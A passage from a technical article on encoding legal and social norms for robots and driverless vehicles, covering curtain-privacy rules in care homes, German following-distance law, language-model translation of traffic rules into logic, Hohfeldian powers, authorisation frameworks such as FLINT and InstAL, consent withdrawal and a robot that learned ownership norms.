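To follow this rule, the robot must be able to move curtains, understand a request, speak, and recognise when a resident is undressed or distressed. If it cannot detect distress, it can never apply the second exception. The group could then replace "highly distressed" with something the robot can detect, such as a carer pressing a button. Listing the capabilities can also reveal a missing rule. A robot that can see whether residents are dressed has a camera in their bedrooms, and the curtain rule doesn't cover what happens to the pictures.

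"Undressed" and "highly distressed" are both open-textured. For example, it's unclear whether someone in a thin nightgown is undressed. Elicitation lets people who know the residents and the law discuss such cases before anyone writes code. The care home could later show a court that it had consulted widely, but the court could still hold that the robot should have protected an undressed resident's dignity in some other way.

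### Compiling the curtain rule into logic

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate (or "compile") such rules into ordinary propositional logic. They first settle the meaning of ambiguous words. In the curtain rule, "tells" means "asks" when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, but "says" when the robot tells the user why it has left them closed.

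Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in writing "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, which means that φ holds if ψ is false. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" settles only what happens if she isn't in Rome. Someone can add, without contradiction, that she may attend remotely if she is there. Troquard and colleagues therefore reject the reading that exactly one of φ and ψ is true. If the sentence continues with "in which case χ", they add a second part, ψ → χ.

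Next, they assign a letter to each piece of information. Three letters stand for what the robot senses:

- a: the user asks the robot to open the curtains.
- d: the user is dressed.
- h: the user is highly distressed.

Three more stand for obligations:

- o: the robot must open the curtains.
- n: the robot must not open the curtains.
- s: the robot must say why it can't open them.

The compiled rule is

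(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

If the user has asked, there are four cases:

| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Open (o) |
| Yes | Yes | Open (o) |
| No | No | Don't open, and say why (n ∧ s) |
| No | Yes | Open (o) |

If the robot can't tell whether the user is dressed, it must still open the curtains when the user is highly distressed, because the rule requires this either way. When the user is calm, the robot has no instruction. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule as an answer set program, which treats a missing fact as false, so it counts the user as undressed and leaves a calm user's curtains closed. This protects the user's privacy, but the program also counts a user as calm when the robot has failed to notice their distress.

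If nobody has asked the robot to open the curtains, a is false and no obligation follows. A robot with a timer could open every curtain at eight in the morning, even in front of an undressed resident, without breaking the rule. The privacy principle covers more than the rule the group derived from it, so the care home needs another rule for unrequested openings.

### Whether "must open" and "must not open" can both hold

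The encoding allows o and n to be true together, even though they look like opposites to a reader. The logic treats them as unrelated statements, like "it is raining" and "it is Tuesday". For a calm, undressed user, for example, the formula is true when o, n and s are all true.

With only the curtain rule, the robot never concludes that both duties apply, since no row of the table contains both. But suppose the care home adds a rule that the curtains must be open whenever a fire alarm sounds, so that firefighters can see in. This is f → o, where f stands for the alarm. If a calm, undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains during an alarm, o and n both follow. The robot can't obey both duties, yet a program that looks for contradictions finds none. Troquard and colleagues say their method makes it effortless to verify that a set of rules is consistent, but the check can't detect this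 kind of conflict.

The remedy is to add ¬(o ∧ n), which plays the role of principle D in standard deontic logic. Even then, checking the rules alone isn't enough, because they are consistent as long as nobody asks and no alarm sounds. The designer has to check them together with each possible combination of sensed facts. Here a, d, h and f give 16 combinations, and exactly one fails, which is best found before the robot is in use. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025) describes a framework that checks SLEEC rules for consistency before using them to verify a robot.

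### How far an exception reaches

In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard extend the example to a building with many rooms. They add a third exception, which says that if the user and the window are in different rooms, the robot leaves the curtains closed and says so. They also make a later exception override everything before it, whereas in the earlier translation each exception qualifies only the one before it.

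The two translations give the same result in all four rows of the table, so testing the original rule could not tell them apart. With the third exception added, they give different results whenever the user is dressed and in another room. The earlier translation checks the third exception only if the user is undressed and highly distressed, so the robot would open the curtains. Under the newer translation, it would leave them closed, which is surely what the care home wants.

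Overriding is sometimes wrong. Suppose a delivery robot must bring a parcel to the customer's door, unless the customer is out, in which case it goes to the neighbour, unless the neighbour is out, in which case it returns to the depot. If the customer is at home and the neighbour is out, the overriding translation sends the parcel back to the depot. Both examples have the same form in English, so people have to say which reading they intend.

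### How much computing the rules need

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, even if every condition and obligation is a single letter or its negation. One counterexample shows that an obligation doesn't follow, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem becomes easy if every condition is a negated letter and every obligation is an unnegated one. The curtain rule doesn't meet that restriction because its first condition is the unnegated letter a.

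This result describes the worst case, which a robot may never encounter. Mirani and colleagues assume that the facts come from sensors, that conditions mention only those facts, that the rules are consistent and that no rule involves time. The program then only has to look up which conditions are true. Using Datalog, a language for querying facts with rules, they processed a million users and ten million rooms in about 12 seconds on a laptop. Adding rules increased the computing time more than adding facts did, and a set of about 1,000 rules took up to 15 minutes. They measured computing time on artificial data and didn't put the rules on a robot.

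### From a traffic statute to a formula

The second route starts with the text of a law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that several groups have written parts of German traffic law in temporal logic, first for motorways and later for intersections. Others have put traffic rules into a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Encoding a whole traffic code is so laborious that most projects encode only some of the rules.

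Zin and colleagues describe a four-stage process from one of the motorway projects: extract the rule, make it concrete, define the terms and build the formula. Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation, the StVO, illustrates the process. It generally requires a driver to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle brakes suddenly.

To make the duty concrete, let both cars be moving when the leader brakes:

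1. The leader travels at speed v₁ and slows at rate b₁, so it covers v₁²/(2b₁) before it stops.
2. The follower travels at speed v₂, reacts after time t and slows at rate b₂. As for the robot at the kerb, its stopping distance is v₂t + v₂²/(2b₂).
3. The follower stops behind the leader if the gap between them, plus the leader's braking distance, is at least the follower's whole stopping distance.

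The smallest safe gap is therefore

d = v₂t + v₂²/(2b₂) − v₁²/(2b₁).

With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a reaction time of 0.3 s, and braking of 8 m/s² for the follower and 10 m/s² for the leader, this gives

d = (30 × 0.3) + 900/16 − 900/20 = 9 + 56.25 − 45 = 20.25 m.

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the statute. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses the same formula in a system for automated driving, with a reaction time of 0.4 s and braking of 6 m/s² for the follower. If the leader still brakes at 10 m/s², the gap becomes 42 m, about twice as long.

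Lin and colleagues state the formula only for cases where the leader can brake harder than the follower. This condition matters because the derivation compares only where the two cars stop. If we swap the braking rates in the example, the follower needs a gap of 1.8 m, because it gets closer to the leader until its stronger brakes bring the two cars to the same speed. The formula gives −2.25 m, which would make any gap seem safe.

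The last two stages are short. The engineer defines one term for a vehicle being ahead and another for keeping more than the distance d, and then writes

ALWAYS (Ahead → KeepsSafeDistance).

### The legal judgments inside the numbers

Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the required gap:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 20.25 m |
| The leader brakes only as hard as the follower, at 8 m/s² | 9 m |
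| Both cars brake half as hard on a wet road | 31.5 m |
| The follower takes 1 s to react | 41.25 m |
| The leader hits an obstacle and stops dead | 65.25 m |

Each row raises a legal question. Does "brakes suddenly" include the car ahead crashing into something? May the follower assume that the car ahead has ordinary brakes, or must it allow for the best brakes on the market? May a machine that reacts faster than a person also follow more closely? BGN, a German accident insurer, calls the section rather unspecific and warns drivers that BGN's own stopping distances hold only on a dry road with ideal tyres. An engineer who chooses b₂ therefore also decides how worn the tyres may be before the car has to drop back.

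The formula also omits two of the statute's qualifications. The StVO requires the distance only "as a rule", but ALWAYS allows no exceptions. For simplicity, Lin and colleagues omit the treatment of cars that have just cut in from their printed version. The StVO also requires that the driver be able to stop *safely*, but a follower that starts exactly 20.25 m behind the leader stops with the two bumpers touching.

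Other benchmarks for following distance vary widely. *Tailgating Offenses*, a page for learner drivers, describes a German guideline of half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 m at 108 km/h. Austria has a similar duty to keep enough distance. According to oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance*, drivers there risk an entry on their record if the gap is under 0.4 s, and lose their licence for at least six months if it is under 0.2 s. The illustrative gap of 20.25 m lasts 0.675 s, which is well above the Austrian thresholds but far below the German guideline. A gap long enough to avoid the heavier penalties may still breach the duty, and a guideline may be stricter than the law, so the engineer has to know whether the number is meant to represent the legal duty, a penalty threshold or a guideline.

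Formalizing terms without numbers can also involve hidden judgments. German law forbids drivers to brake abruptly without a reason. Lin and colleagues count braking as justified when the car is carrying out a fail-safe manoeuvre, so the test depends on the state of the car's software and not on the road. A car that braked abruptly because a faulty sensor triggered this manoeuvre would pass.

One way to keep these judgments visible is to leave the numbers out of the rule. The rule can refer to a safe distance, as the statute does, while a separate list gives each value, who chose it and why. The encoding then stays close to the text, and a court that disagrees with the reaction time can have it changed without changing the rule. Manas and colleagues report a project in which legal experts validated the encoding to make sure that any thresholds it introduced were legally defensible.

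### Translating traffic law with language models

Because translation by hand is slow, researchers have begun to use large language models for it. Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, which newer models had surpassed by the time their study appeared. They gave it English versions of 20 rules from German court decisions about one road marking, the solid white line, and asked it to translate each into Prolog, a logic programming language. Every method they tested included a list of 60 existing terms for the model to reuse.

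The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the model received ordinary English with 19 worked examples. In the second, it received a more regular form of English, also with 19 examples. In the third, it received no examples but worked through four stages: identifying who does what and whether it is allowed, describing the traffic scene in plain words, mapping the description to logical terms, and writing the code with an explanation. The researchers then judged by hand whether each program ran and was faithful to the rule.

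| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regular English | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Ordinary English | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Four stages | 15 of 20 | 25% |

The four-stage method corrected four of the errors made with ordinary English and introduced one new error. With only 20 rules, this difference could easily be due to chance. Even the best method got a quarter of the rules wrong.

Some of the mistakes reversed or loosened the law. In a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left, the ordinary-English method wrote "and". All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line, because none represented the link between the narrow lane and the ban. They also failed on two rules that aren't simple instructions to a driver. One lets a pedestrian trust that no car is coming the wrong way, and the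 other specifies which prohibition a driver who crosses the line has *not* broken. The model translated many "unless" clauses correctly, but it didn't consistently rank conflicting rules, and it tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, and labelled each with the situations it covers, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection". They then trained a short prompt for each tag to help a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether the tag fitted a provision. Without this training, the model found 95.6% of the correct tags, but only 19.3% of the tags it chose were correct. Training raised the second figure to 76.3% and left the first almost unchanged, at 95.3%.

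The remaining errors matter because the system applies a provision only when all its tags are present. If the model adds a wrong tag, the system fails to apply a provision that it should, without any warning, and if the model misses a tag, the system applies the provision too widely.

In a second test, the system derived what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features, drawn from 5,897 recorded scenarios. Jian and colleagues compared the results with requirements people had derived by hand. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, the system scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, while the best alternatives scored 0.364 and 0.390. They report the gains as 36.9% and 38.2%, but these figures are percentage points.

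Counting shared words is a weak test of legal accuracy. In English, "reduce speed to 60 km/h" and "reduce speed to 80 km/h" share four of their five words and would score 0.8. The scores therefore don't give an error rate the way the manual check of the 20 German rules does.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well eight models could apply legislation directly, without first translating it into rules. Marek Sergot and colleagues had encoded the same legislation as a logic program some forty years earlier. The leading models answered all 43 questions about simpler eligibility rules correctly, but models failed when several clauses interacted under two or more levels of "unless". Individual failures appeared and disappeared as companies updated their models. The paper predicts that scores will improve but that this pattern will last, which only later tests can confirm.

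### Errors that a syntax check misses

A syntax check tests whether a program follows the grammar of its language. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that standard parsers and theorem provers can't automatically detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning. Three invented encodings of the white-line rules, all valid Prolog, show the difference.

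- **A lost exception:** `prohibited(cross(D,L)) :- driver(D), solid_white(L).` This forbids drivers to cross any solid white line. One of the 20 rules allows them to cross the line that marks the edge of the carriageway.
- **A wrong scope:** `prohibited(overtake(D,V)) :- driver(D), vehicle(V), beside_solid_line(D).` This forbids all overtaking beside a solid line. The original forbids only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane, and another rule allows a driver to overtake without touching the line.
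- **An invented threshold:** `sufficient_distance(D,X) :- gap(D,X,G), G >= 1.0.` The rule on overtaking requires a "sufficient distance" from other road users and gives no number. A different rule, on stopping, really does contain a figure of 3 m, and nothing in the code shows that one number comes from a court and the other doesn't.

In some of Zin and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 avoided the third mistake by writing a term for a safe distance but leaving it undefined. This is faithful to the law, but the program can't run until someone supplies the value.

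When a language model translates requirements into formal logic, errors of meaning can greatly outnumber errors of syntax. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies 137 faults in a language model's failed translations of engineering requirements, which are not laws but have a similar form. Two of the faults were syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even though the system had violated the requirement. A monitor using one of those 23 formulas could report a violation as compliance.

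*Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models turning legal text into logic also added material with no basis in the source, including obligations and assumptions about harm. The paper calls it "scope laundering" when a conclusion appears to follow from the text but doesn't.

People make such mistakes too. The list of errors in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) draws on a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students, who confused "and" with "if" and dropped negations. In a second example of a SLEEC rule from Troquard and colleagues, a post office customer can let a blind person go first. Ana has number 3 and Luc, who is blind, has number 5. At turn 3 the program calls Luc and thanks Ana. But the rule doesn't exchange their numbers, so unless other software does, the program will call Luc again at turn 5 and never call Ana.

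Running through a whole morning at the post office would expose that fault, and test cases can find some of the others. A case where a driver crosses an edge line reveals the lost exception, and one where a car passes a motorcycle within its own lane reveals the wrong scope. The invented threshold is harder to catch, because a gap of 1.2 m satisfies it and there may be no court ruling on a gap of that size. A reviewer can find it by comparing the code with the text phrase by phrase and asking where the 1.0 came from. This is much easier if the encoding is isomorphic.

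## Representing powers, authorisations and consent

The rule set for the staff-only gate permits an admitted robot to be inside, regardless of who admitted it. Another program supplies *admitted* as a fact, so anyone who can set it can let vehicles onto the site, whether or not the operator gave them that authority.

A list of obligations and permissions describes the legal position at one moment. From the list alone, the robot can't work out who could change that position by waving it through, or that it could ask at the booth. The operator employs a guard to decide whether to let a robot through when it arrives, so an engineer can't write down every permission in advance.

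### Hohfeld's four pairs

In the 1910s, Wesley Hohfeld sorted legal relations into pairs. Each pair describes one relation from both sides, so if one party has a claim, the other has a duty.

| Pair | Meaning | At the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and duty | One party must do something for the other | The customer has a claim to the parcel, and the courier firm has a duty to deliver it |
| Liberty and no-claim | One party owes the other no duty to refrain | After the guard's wave, the firm is at liberty to send the robot in, and the operator has no claim that it stay out |
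| Power and liability | One party can change the other's legal position | The guard can admit the robot, and the firm is liable to have its position changed |
| Immunity and disability | One party cannot change the other's legal position | A passer-by is unable to cancel the admission, and the firm is immune from the attempt |

"Liability" here has nothing to do with paying damages. The firm is liable to a change that it wants.

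Hohfeld's pairs also record whom a duty is owed to, which the formula O p leaves out. Suppose a neighbour has a court order that keeps vehicles off the same road. The robot then has two duties to stay outside, one owed to the operator and one to the neighbour, and the guard's wave removes only the duty to the operator. Software that stored both duties as a single "must stay outside" would wrongly delete the duty to the neighbour as well.

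In *On the Interactional Meaning of Fundamental Legal Concepts*, Sileno, Boer and van Engers examine these relations in a sale. An offer gives the buyer the power to accept, and acceptance creates the duties to pay and deliver. In their model, each of these acts by one party has a matching act of recognition by the other. They therefore interpret liability as an obligation to acknowledge that the legal position has changed. The delivery robot's software must likewise detect a guard's wave and update its record, or the wave is of little use.

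They also distinguish being free to ignore an act from being forbidden to give effect to it. A robot should be forbidden to treat a passer-by's wave as an admission. If the robot were merely free to ignore the wave, it would also be free to act on it.

### Binding but forbidden, free but futile

Hohfeld warned his readers not to confuse a legal power with the physical ability to exercise it or the liberty to do so. Suppose again that the guard keeps the power to admit robots all evening, but the operator has said to admit none after six. Four people who wave at the robot can then be in four different positions:

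| | Free to wave | Forbidden to wave |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the power to admit** | The guard at five: the robot is admitted | The guard at seven: the robot is admitted, and the guard has broken a duty |
| **Lacks the power** | A passer-by: nothing changes | An off-duty guard with orders to keep away from the gate: the robot is not admitted, and the guard has broken a duty |

A program that stores one "allowed" flag for each person can't represent this table. If the flag means permission to wave, the robot refuses the guard's valid wave at seven and obeys the passer-by's invalid one. If it means power, the robot treats all four waves correctly, but the operator can't tell from its log that the guard disobeyed.

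Binding acts that break a rule are common in digital markets. A trading platform can check each transaction before executing it, but Sileno and colleagues point out in their 2023 study of power and permission that a fraud may consist of many transactions that look suspicious only when seen together. The platform executes them all, and the fraud is discovered afterwards.

Software can also classify an act that has no legal effect as a violation. Slootweg, Rutledge and colleagues encode part of an American health-privacy law in *The Implementation of Hohfeldian Legal Concepts with Semantic Web Technologies*. In their example, a hospital is at liberty to use a patient's health records, and the patient, Fred, has no claim that it stop. They count Fred's attempt to prohibit the use as an infringement. But in Hohfeld's scheme, having no claim doesn't give Fred a duty to keep quiet. He is free to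 object, though his objection doesn't bind the hospital. A care robot built on their version could log a violation against a patient for complaining.

### Institutions as allocators of ability

Most formal work on powers describes what they do once somebody has them. Sileno and colleagues (2023) ask why an institution creates them. They treat the institution as a single agent with desires. Obligations correspond to what this agent wants, prohibitions to what it doesn't want, and powers to abilities it grants to get what it wants.

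The basic rule is ordinary reasoning from ends to means:

Des⁺(C) ∧ ¬Holds(C) ∧ Holds(causes⁺(A, C)) → Des⁺(A)

If an institution wants a condition that doesn't hold yet, it should want an act that would bring that condition about. For example, if it wants the delivery robot admitted, and the guard's wave would admit it, the institution should want the guard to wave. If nobody can bring about the condition, but some act would give someone the ability, the institution should want that act. An operator who wants deliveries should therefore appoint a guard. Once the guard has the power to admit the robot, other rules count against acts that would take that power away.

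These conclusions are provisional. Sileno and colleagues compare them to duties that hold unless something outweighs them, so an operator who learns that the guard takes bribes can still dismiss him.

The account also suggests why an institution might leave someone with a power but forbid its use. The operator wants deliveries during the day but no robots on the site at night. Removing the guard's power at six would prevent night-time admissions, but it would also keep out an urgent delivery of medicine. If the guard keeps the power but has orders not to use it, the guard can still admit the medicine and explain the breach in the morning.

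Sileno and colleagues implemented the rules as an answer set program and tried them on small examples. Their model doesn't represent time, so it can't express an admission that ends at six or one that the operator cancels at half past five.

### An authorisation in FLINT

Sileno and colleagues take from H. L. A. Hart a list of three things that a legal power usually specifies: who qualifies to use it, how they must use it, and which rights and duties they can change. An authorisation given under such a power also needs an end. For the delivery robot, the details might be:

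- **Who grants it:** the guard on duty, by waving.
- **Scope:** robot 7 may use the road from the gate to the loading bay.
- **Expiry:** 18:00.
- **Withdrawal:** the operator may end it earlier by radio.

FLINT is a language for describing norms in terms of acts and their effects. It is meant to let legal experts agree on what a set of rules means and to give programmers a basis for software. *The FLINT Ontology* (Breteler, van Gessel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines its concepts. A FLINT model consists of frames, which are templates with slots. An act frame specifies the actor, the recipient, the object involved, what must be true beforehand, and which facts the act creates and terminates. Each act frame thus describes a power of the actor and a liability of the recipient.

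The authorisation needs at least three act frames, each with robot 7 and the road as its object:

| | Admit | Enter | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | Guard on duty | Courier firm | Operator |
| **Recipient** | Courier firm | Operator | Courier firm |
| **Precondition** | The guard's authority is in force | The admission exists, and it is before 18:00 | The admission exists, and the robot is inside |
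| **Creates** | The admission | The fact that the robot is inside, and a duty to leave by 18:00 | A duty to leave at once |
| **Terminates** | Nothing | Nothing | The admission |

Every duty in FLINT has a holder and a claimant, here the courier firm and the operator. At least one act must create the duty and at least one must end it, so the model also needs a frame for leaving. FLINT has no slot for conditional effects, so withdrawing the admission of a robot that is still outside needs a separate frame that does not create the duty to leave.

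Expiry is awkward to encode. Breteler and colleagues assume that the normative position changes only when somebody acts. In their main example, a library member who keeps a book too long owes a fine only once a librarian imposes it. But the robot's admission is meant to expire at six o'clock without anyone acting. The frames above handle this by including the time in the precondition for entering, much as Breteler and colleagues suggest for the library fine, and by making the act of entering create the duty to leave. The admission stays in the model after six, however. If another rule lets admitted robots use the charging point and its author forgets to include the time, robot 7 could claim a place there at midnight.

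The guard's wave at seven raises a different problem, because a single FLINT frame cannot make it valid but unlawful. A FLINT precondition states when someone can perform an act legally, and Breteler and colleagues also use preconditions to determine when an act is valid. If the engineer adds "before 18:00" to the frame for admitting, the wave has no effect. Without that condition, the wave is both valid and lawful. The engineer therefore has to write a second frame for late admissions, which admits the robot and creates a duty for the guard to answer to the operator.

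### The same authorisation in InstAL

InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, starts from events instead of frames. As Padget (2019) describes in *Representing and reasoning about policy for agent-based simulation*, an event in the outside world generates an institutional event if certain conditions hold. InstAL expresses counts-as rules this way. The institutional event then initiates or terminates facts, and an initiated fact stays true until another event terminates it. Powers, permissions and obligations can all be facts in InstAL.

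Written out in words instead of InstAL's own syntax, the authorisation becomes:

1. The guard's wave generates *admit*, if the guard has the power to admit.
2. *Admit* initiates the permission for robot 7 to use the road to the loading bay.
3. The operator's radio message generates *withdraw*.
4. A clock signal at 18:00 generates *expire*.
5. *Withdraw* and *expire* both terminate the permission, and they initiate a duty to leave if the robot is inside.
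6. The robot's driving out generates *leave*, which terminates the duty.

One afternoon might then go as follows:

| Time | Event | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | The guard waves | Robot 7 has permission to use the road |
| 17:10 | The robot drives in | The robot is inside |
| 17:30 | The guard's shift ends | The guard loses the power to admit, but the robot's permission remains |
| 17:40 | The operator withdraws the admission | The permission ends, and the robot has a duty to leave |
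| 17:43 | The robot drives out | The duty ends |
| 18:00 | The clock signal arrives | Nothing, because the permission has already ended and the robot is outside |

The entry for 17:30 depends on whether the site's rules cancel every admission when the guard who gave it goes off duty. If they did, the engineer would have to add a line for that rule.

InstAL represents the power to admit and the permission to use it as separate facts, so it can handle the guard who works late and waves at seven. The wave still generates *admit*, and another line makes it also generate a breach if the guard lacks permission. InstAL can also connect several institutions, so the wave could count as an admission under the site's rules and a breach under the guard's employment contract.

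Facts that persist until something ends them are risky if the message that should end them might not arrive. If the clock signal fails at 18:00, robot 7's permission to use the road continues indefinitely. InstAL also has facts that hold only while their conditions do, and these are safer for permissions that expire. An engineer could define the permission as holding while an admission exists and the time is before 18:00, although this would not detect a withdrawal message that failed to arrive.

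FLINT is easier for a lawyer to check, because each frame names the people involved and resembles a provision in a statute. InstAL is better at tracking a robot's position under the rules from minute to minute. In 2023 Breteler and colleagues were still developing a program to reason with FLINT frames. They had checked their ontology for consistency on sample data and modelled example cases such as the library's rules. Padget uses InstAL for simulation, with a water-management policy as the example. An engineer could have lawyers agree on the FLINT frames and then translate them into InstAL events, though someone would have to check that the translation kept the difference between an invalid act and a forbidden one.

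### Consent and its withdrawal

Someone who gives consent uses a power over their own claims. A patient has a claim that nobody lift her out of bed against her will. When she agrees to let a robot do it, the hospital gains the liberty to have the robot lift her. Her consent doesn't extend to a bath, and it affects only duties owed to her. If the hospital's insurer prohibits lifting anyone who weighs more than the robot's rated load, the patient can't waive that limit.

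The patient must also be free to refuse. Sileno and colleagues' 2023 study describes what an explicit legal freedom usually entails, with the freedom to marry as its example. Other people must not interfere with the choice, lower authorities can't make rules that take it away, and the institution must give effect to whatever the person decides. For the patient, this means a nurse mustn't pressure her, a ward manager can't abolish her right to refuse, and the robot must respond when she refuses.

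Their program derived such protections in the marriage example, but it made a mistake when both the person concerned and someone else could bring about the marriage. It correctly forbade the other person to do so, but it also forbade the person whose marriage it was, because it could not distinguish who was entitled to decide. In a hospital, the same mistake would forbid a patient's relatives to make her choice for her, but would also forbid the patient to make it herself.

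Withdrawal of consent should have as few preconditions as possible. If an engineer adds "the robot is idle" to the frame for withdrawing, the patient can't withdraw consent while the robot is lifting her, which is when she is most likely to want to. But she would be worse off if the robot froze with her in mid-air, so withdrawal should end the robot's liberty to continue and create a duty to put her down safely, on the bed or in the chair.

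The robot also has to establish that she hasn't withdrawn consent, which is hard to do. Slootweg and colleagues use OWL, a standard language for ontologies on the web. OWL allows for incomplete information, so a reasoner can't conclude that something didn't happen merely because there is no record of it. They therefore use a separate database query, which looks for a record of withdrawal and treats a missing one as proof that she hasn't withdrawn consent.

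Neither assumption suits consent. If the robot relied on OWL alone, it could never establish that consent still stood, so it could never lift anyone. With the query, it would assume that consent continued even if a message withdrawing it had been lost. It would be safer to require positive evidence of consent, for example from a button beside the patient that reports "not pressed" every second. The robot would begin to put her down if she pressed the button or the reports stopped.

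### A robot that learned who owned what

Ownership determines who may give many of these authorisations. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built an early system that learned who owned objects and what it must not do with them. They point out that a robot told "Don't, that's Casey's!" about a mug can learn that Casey owns the mug, that it must not pick the mug up, and that, as a general rule, it must not pick up things that belong to Casey.

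The system stored rules, permissions and ownership separately. One rule was `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, which means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. The system also stored permissions and bans for particular objects, and the probability that each person owned each object. If the robot was 75% sure that a wallet was Alexis's, the rule applied to the wallet with a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeyed the rule if that strength was above a threshold the user had set. The robot was allowed to do anything that no rule forbade.

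The system learned in three ways:

- It looked for rules that covered the forbidden cases people had pointed out without covering the allowed ones.
- It guessed owners from an object's position and colour and from who had handled it recently.
- It used Bayes' rule to infer ownership from bans.

An invented example shows how the last of these works. The robot thinks there is a 40% chance that Alexis, the only person it knows, owns a box. Someone tells it not to throw the box away. If her ownership is the only possible reason for the ban, the robot concludes that the box is certainly hers. If there is also an independent 50% chance that another rule forbids throwing the box away, the prior probability of a ban is 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.7. Hearing the ban then raises the probability that Alexis owns the box only to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%.

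Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulator with three people and 20 coloured blocks. Each person owned five blocks, and nobody owned the other five. The system had to learn three rules. Averaged over 100 trials, the rules it learned classified 99.5% of cases correctly when it received the correct permissions for every block and knew the owners for certain. With permissions for only a quarter of the blocks, this fell to 78.7%, or 76.1% if it was also unsure about the owners. Assuming that everything was allowed would have given 58.3%.

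In another test, the robot had to learn during a task, with someone correcting each mistake. When told to throw away every block it was allowed to, it made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that ignored the rules. When told to collect blocks, it also averaged 6.3, compared with 8.75 for the robot that ignored the rules. Some mistakes were leaving a block it could have taken, but others were acting on a block that was off limits. Learning by correction would be a poor method when a mistake can't be undone, such as throwing away a photograph that somebody wanted to keep.

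A video also showed the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. One user stopped it from throwing away an object by saying the object was theirs. When a newcomer told the robot to throw away the same object, it refused. The newcomer then claimed to be the object's only owner and repeated the command, and the robot threw it away.

The system had learned the ban well, but it gave anyone who spoke to it the power to lift the ban. Claiming to own something is at most evidence of ownership, and people are normally free to make the claim even when it's false. The robot treated the newcomer's claim as if it had transferred the object. To prevent this, it needed a rule about who can change an ownership record and how, such as through a transfer by the recorded owner.

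Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their system couldn't represent borrowing, which involves time, or the wider rights and duties of owners. A borrower may use a drill until Friday but can't give it away, so the robot would have to treat the borrower's instruction to use the drill differently from an instruction to give it away.

### The technical supervisor in German law

German law on driverless vehicles gives certain powers to a technical supervisor, who does not drive the vehicle, even remotely. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow vehicles without a driver in approved operating areas. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes these vehicles as roughly level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning they do all the driving themselves within limits.

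Section 1d(3) of the Act, in the text published by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve driving manoeuvres. According to the German government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, only the vehicle's autonomous functions steer it. The vehicle can therefore overtake a parked van but may sometimes need approval from the supervisor, who can't carry out the manoeuvre.

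The vehicle doesn't need the supervisor's approval to stop. Either the vehicle or the supervisor can initiate a stop that ends in what the Act calls a "minimal-risk state", in which the vehicle has stopped itself in the safest place possible and switched on its hazard lights. A robot that has to wait for authorisation needs a similar state that it can enter on its own, because it can't assume that the person who can authorise it will answer.

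Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past it is to cross a solid white line. The supervisor looks at the camera images and approves the manoeuvre. The supervisor could be confirming that the lorry won't move, choosing between manoeuvres that are lawful anyway, or lifting the ban on crossing the line. Lifting the ban would require a power over the traffic rules.

The definition in section 1d doesn't specify which of these meanings applies. It refers to section 1e(2), number 4, and section 1e(3) for the supervisor's approvals, so a programmer can't determine an approval's effect from the definition alone. The software should store *approved* and *permitted* as separate facts and derive one from the other only where a provision establishes that inference. Otherwise, it could treat any manoeuvre the supervisor approves as lawful.

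The supervisor can also use a power badly. The Library of Congress (2021) reports that the vehicle's registered keeper must take out additional liability insurance for the supervisor. Here, "liability" means having to pay damages. If an approval leads to a collision, an investigator will need to know who gave it and what that person could see, so the vehicle should log both.

Germany has treated remote steering separately. A draft ordinance of November 2024, published by the European Commission (2024), defines a remotely steered vehicle as one that a person outside it steers using technical equipment. The draft leaves sections 1a to 1k of the Road Traffic Act unchanged. One control room employee might supervise a driverless shuttle in the morning and steer a delivery van remotely in the afternoon. The vehicles would have to check the employee's current role as well as their identity, because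 they would have different powers in each job.

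## Ranking rules and resolving conflicts between them

A town, a site operator, a customer and a guard may all have the power to set rules for the same delivery robot, and some of their rules will conflict. People use the word "conflict" for three different problems:

- **Two rules that the robot cannot both obey.** A contract requires delivery by noon to a desk behind the gate, and the site forbids entry. Both rules are valid, so the courier firm will break one of them and may owe someone compensation.
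- **An exception that defeats a general rule.** The site bans vehicles but lets admitted ones in. An admitted robot breaks no rule by entering, so there is nothing to put right.
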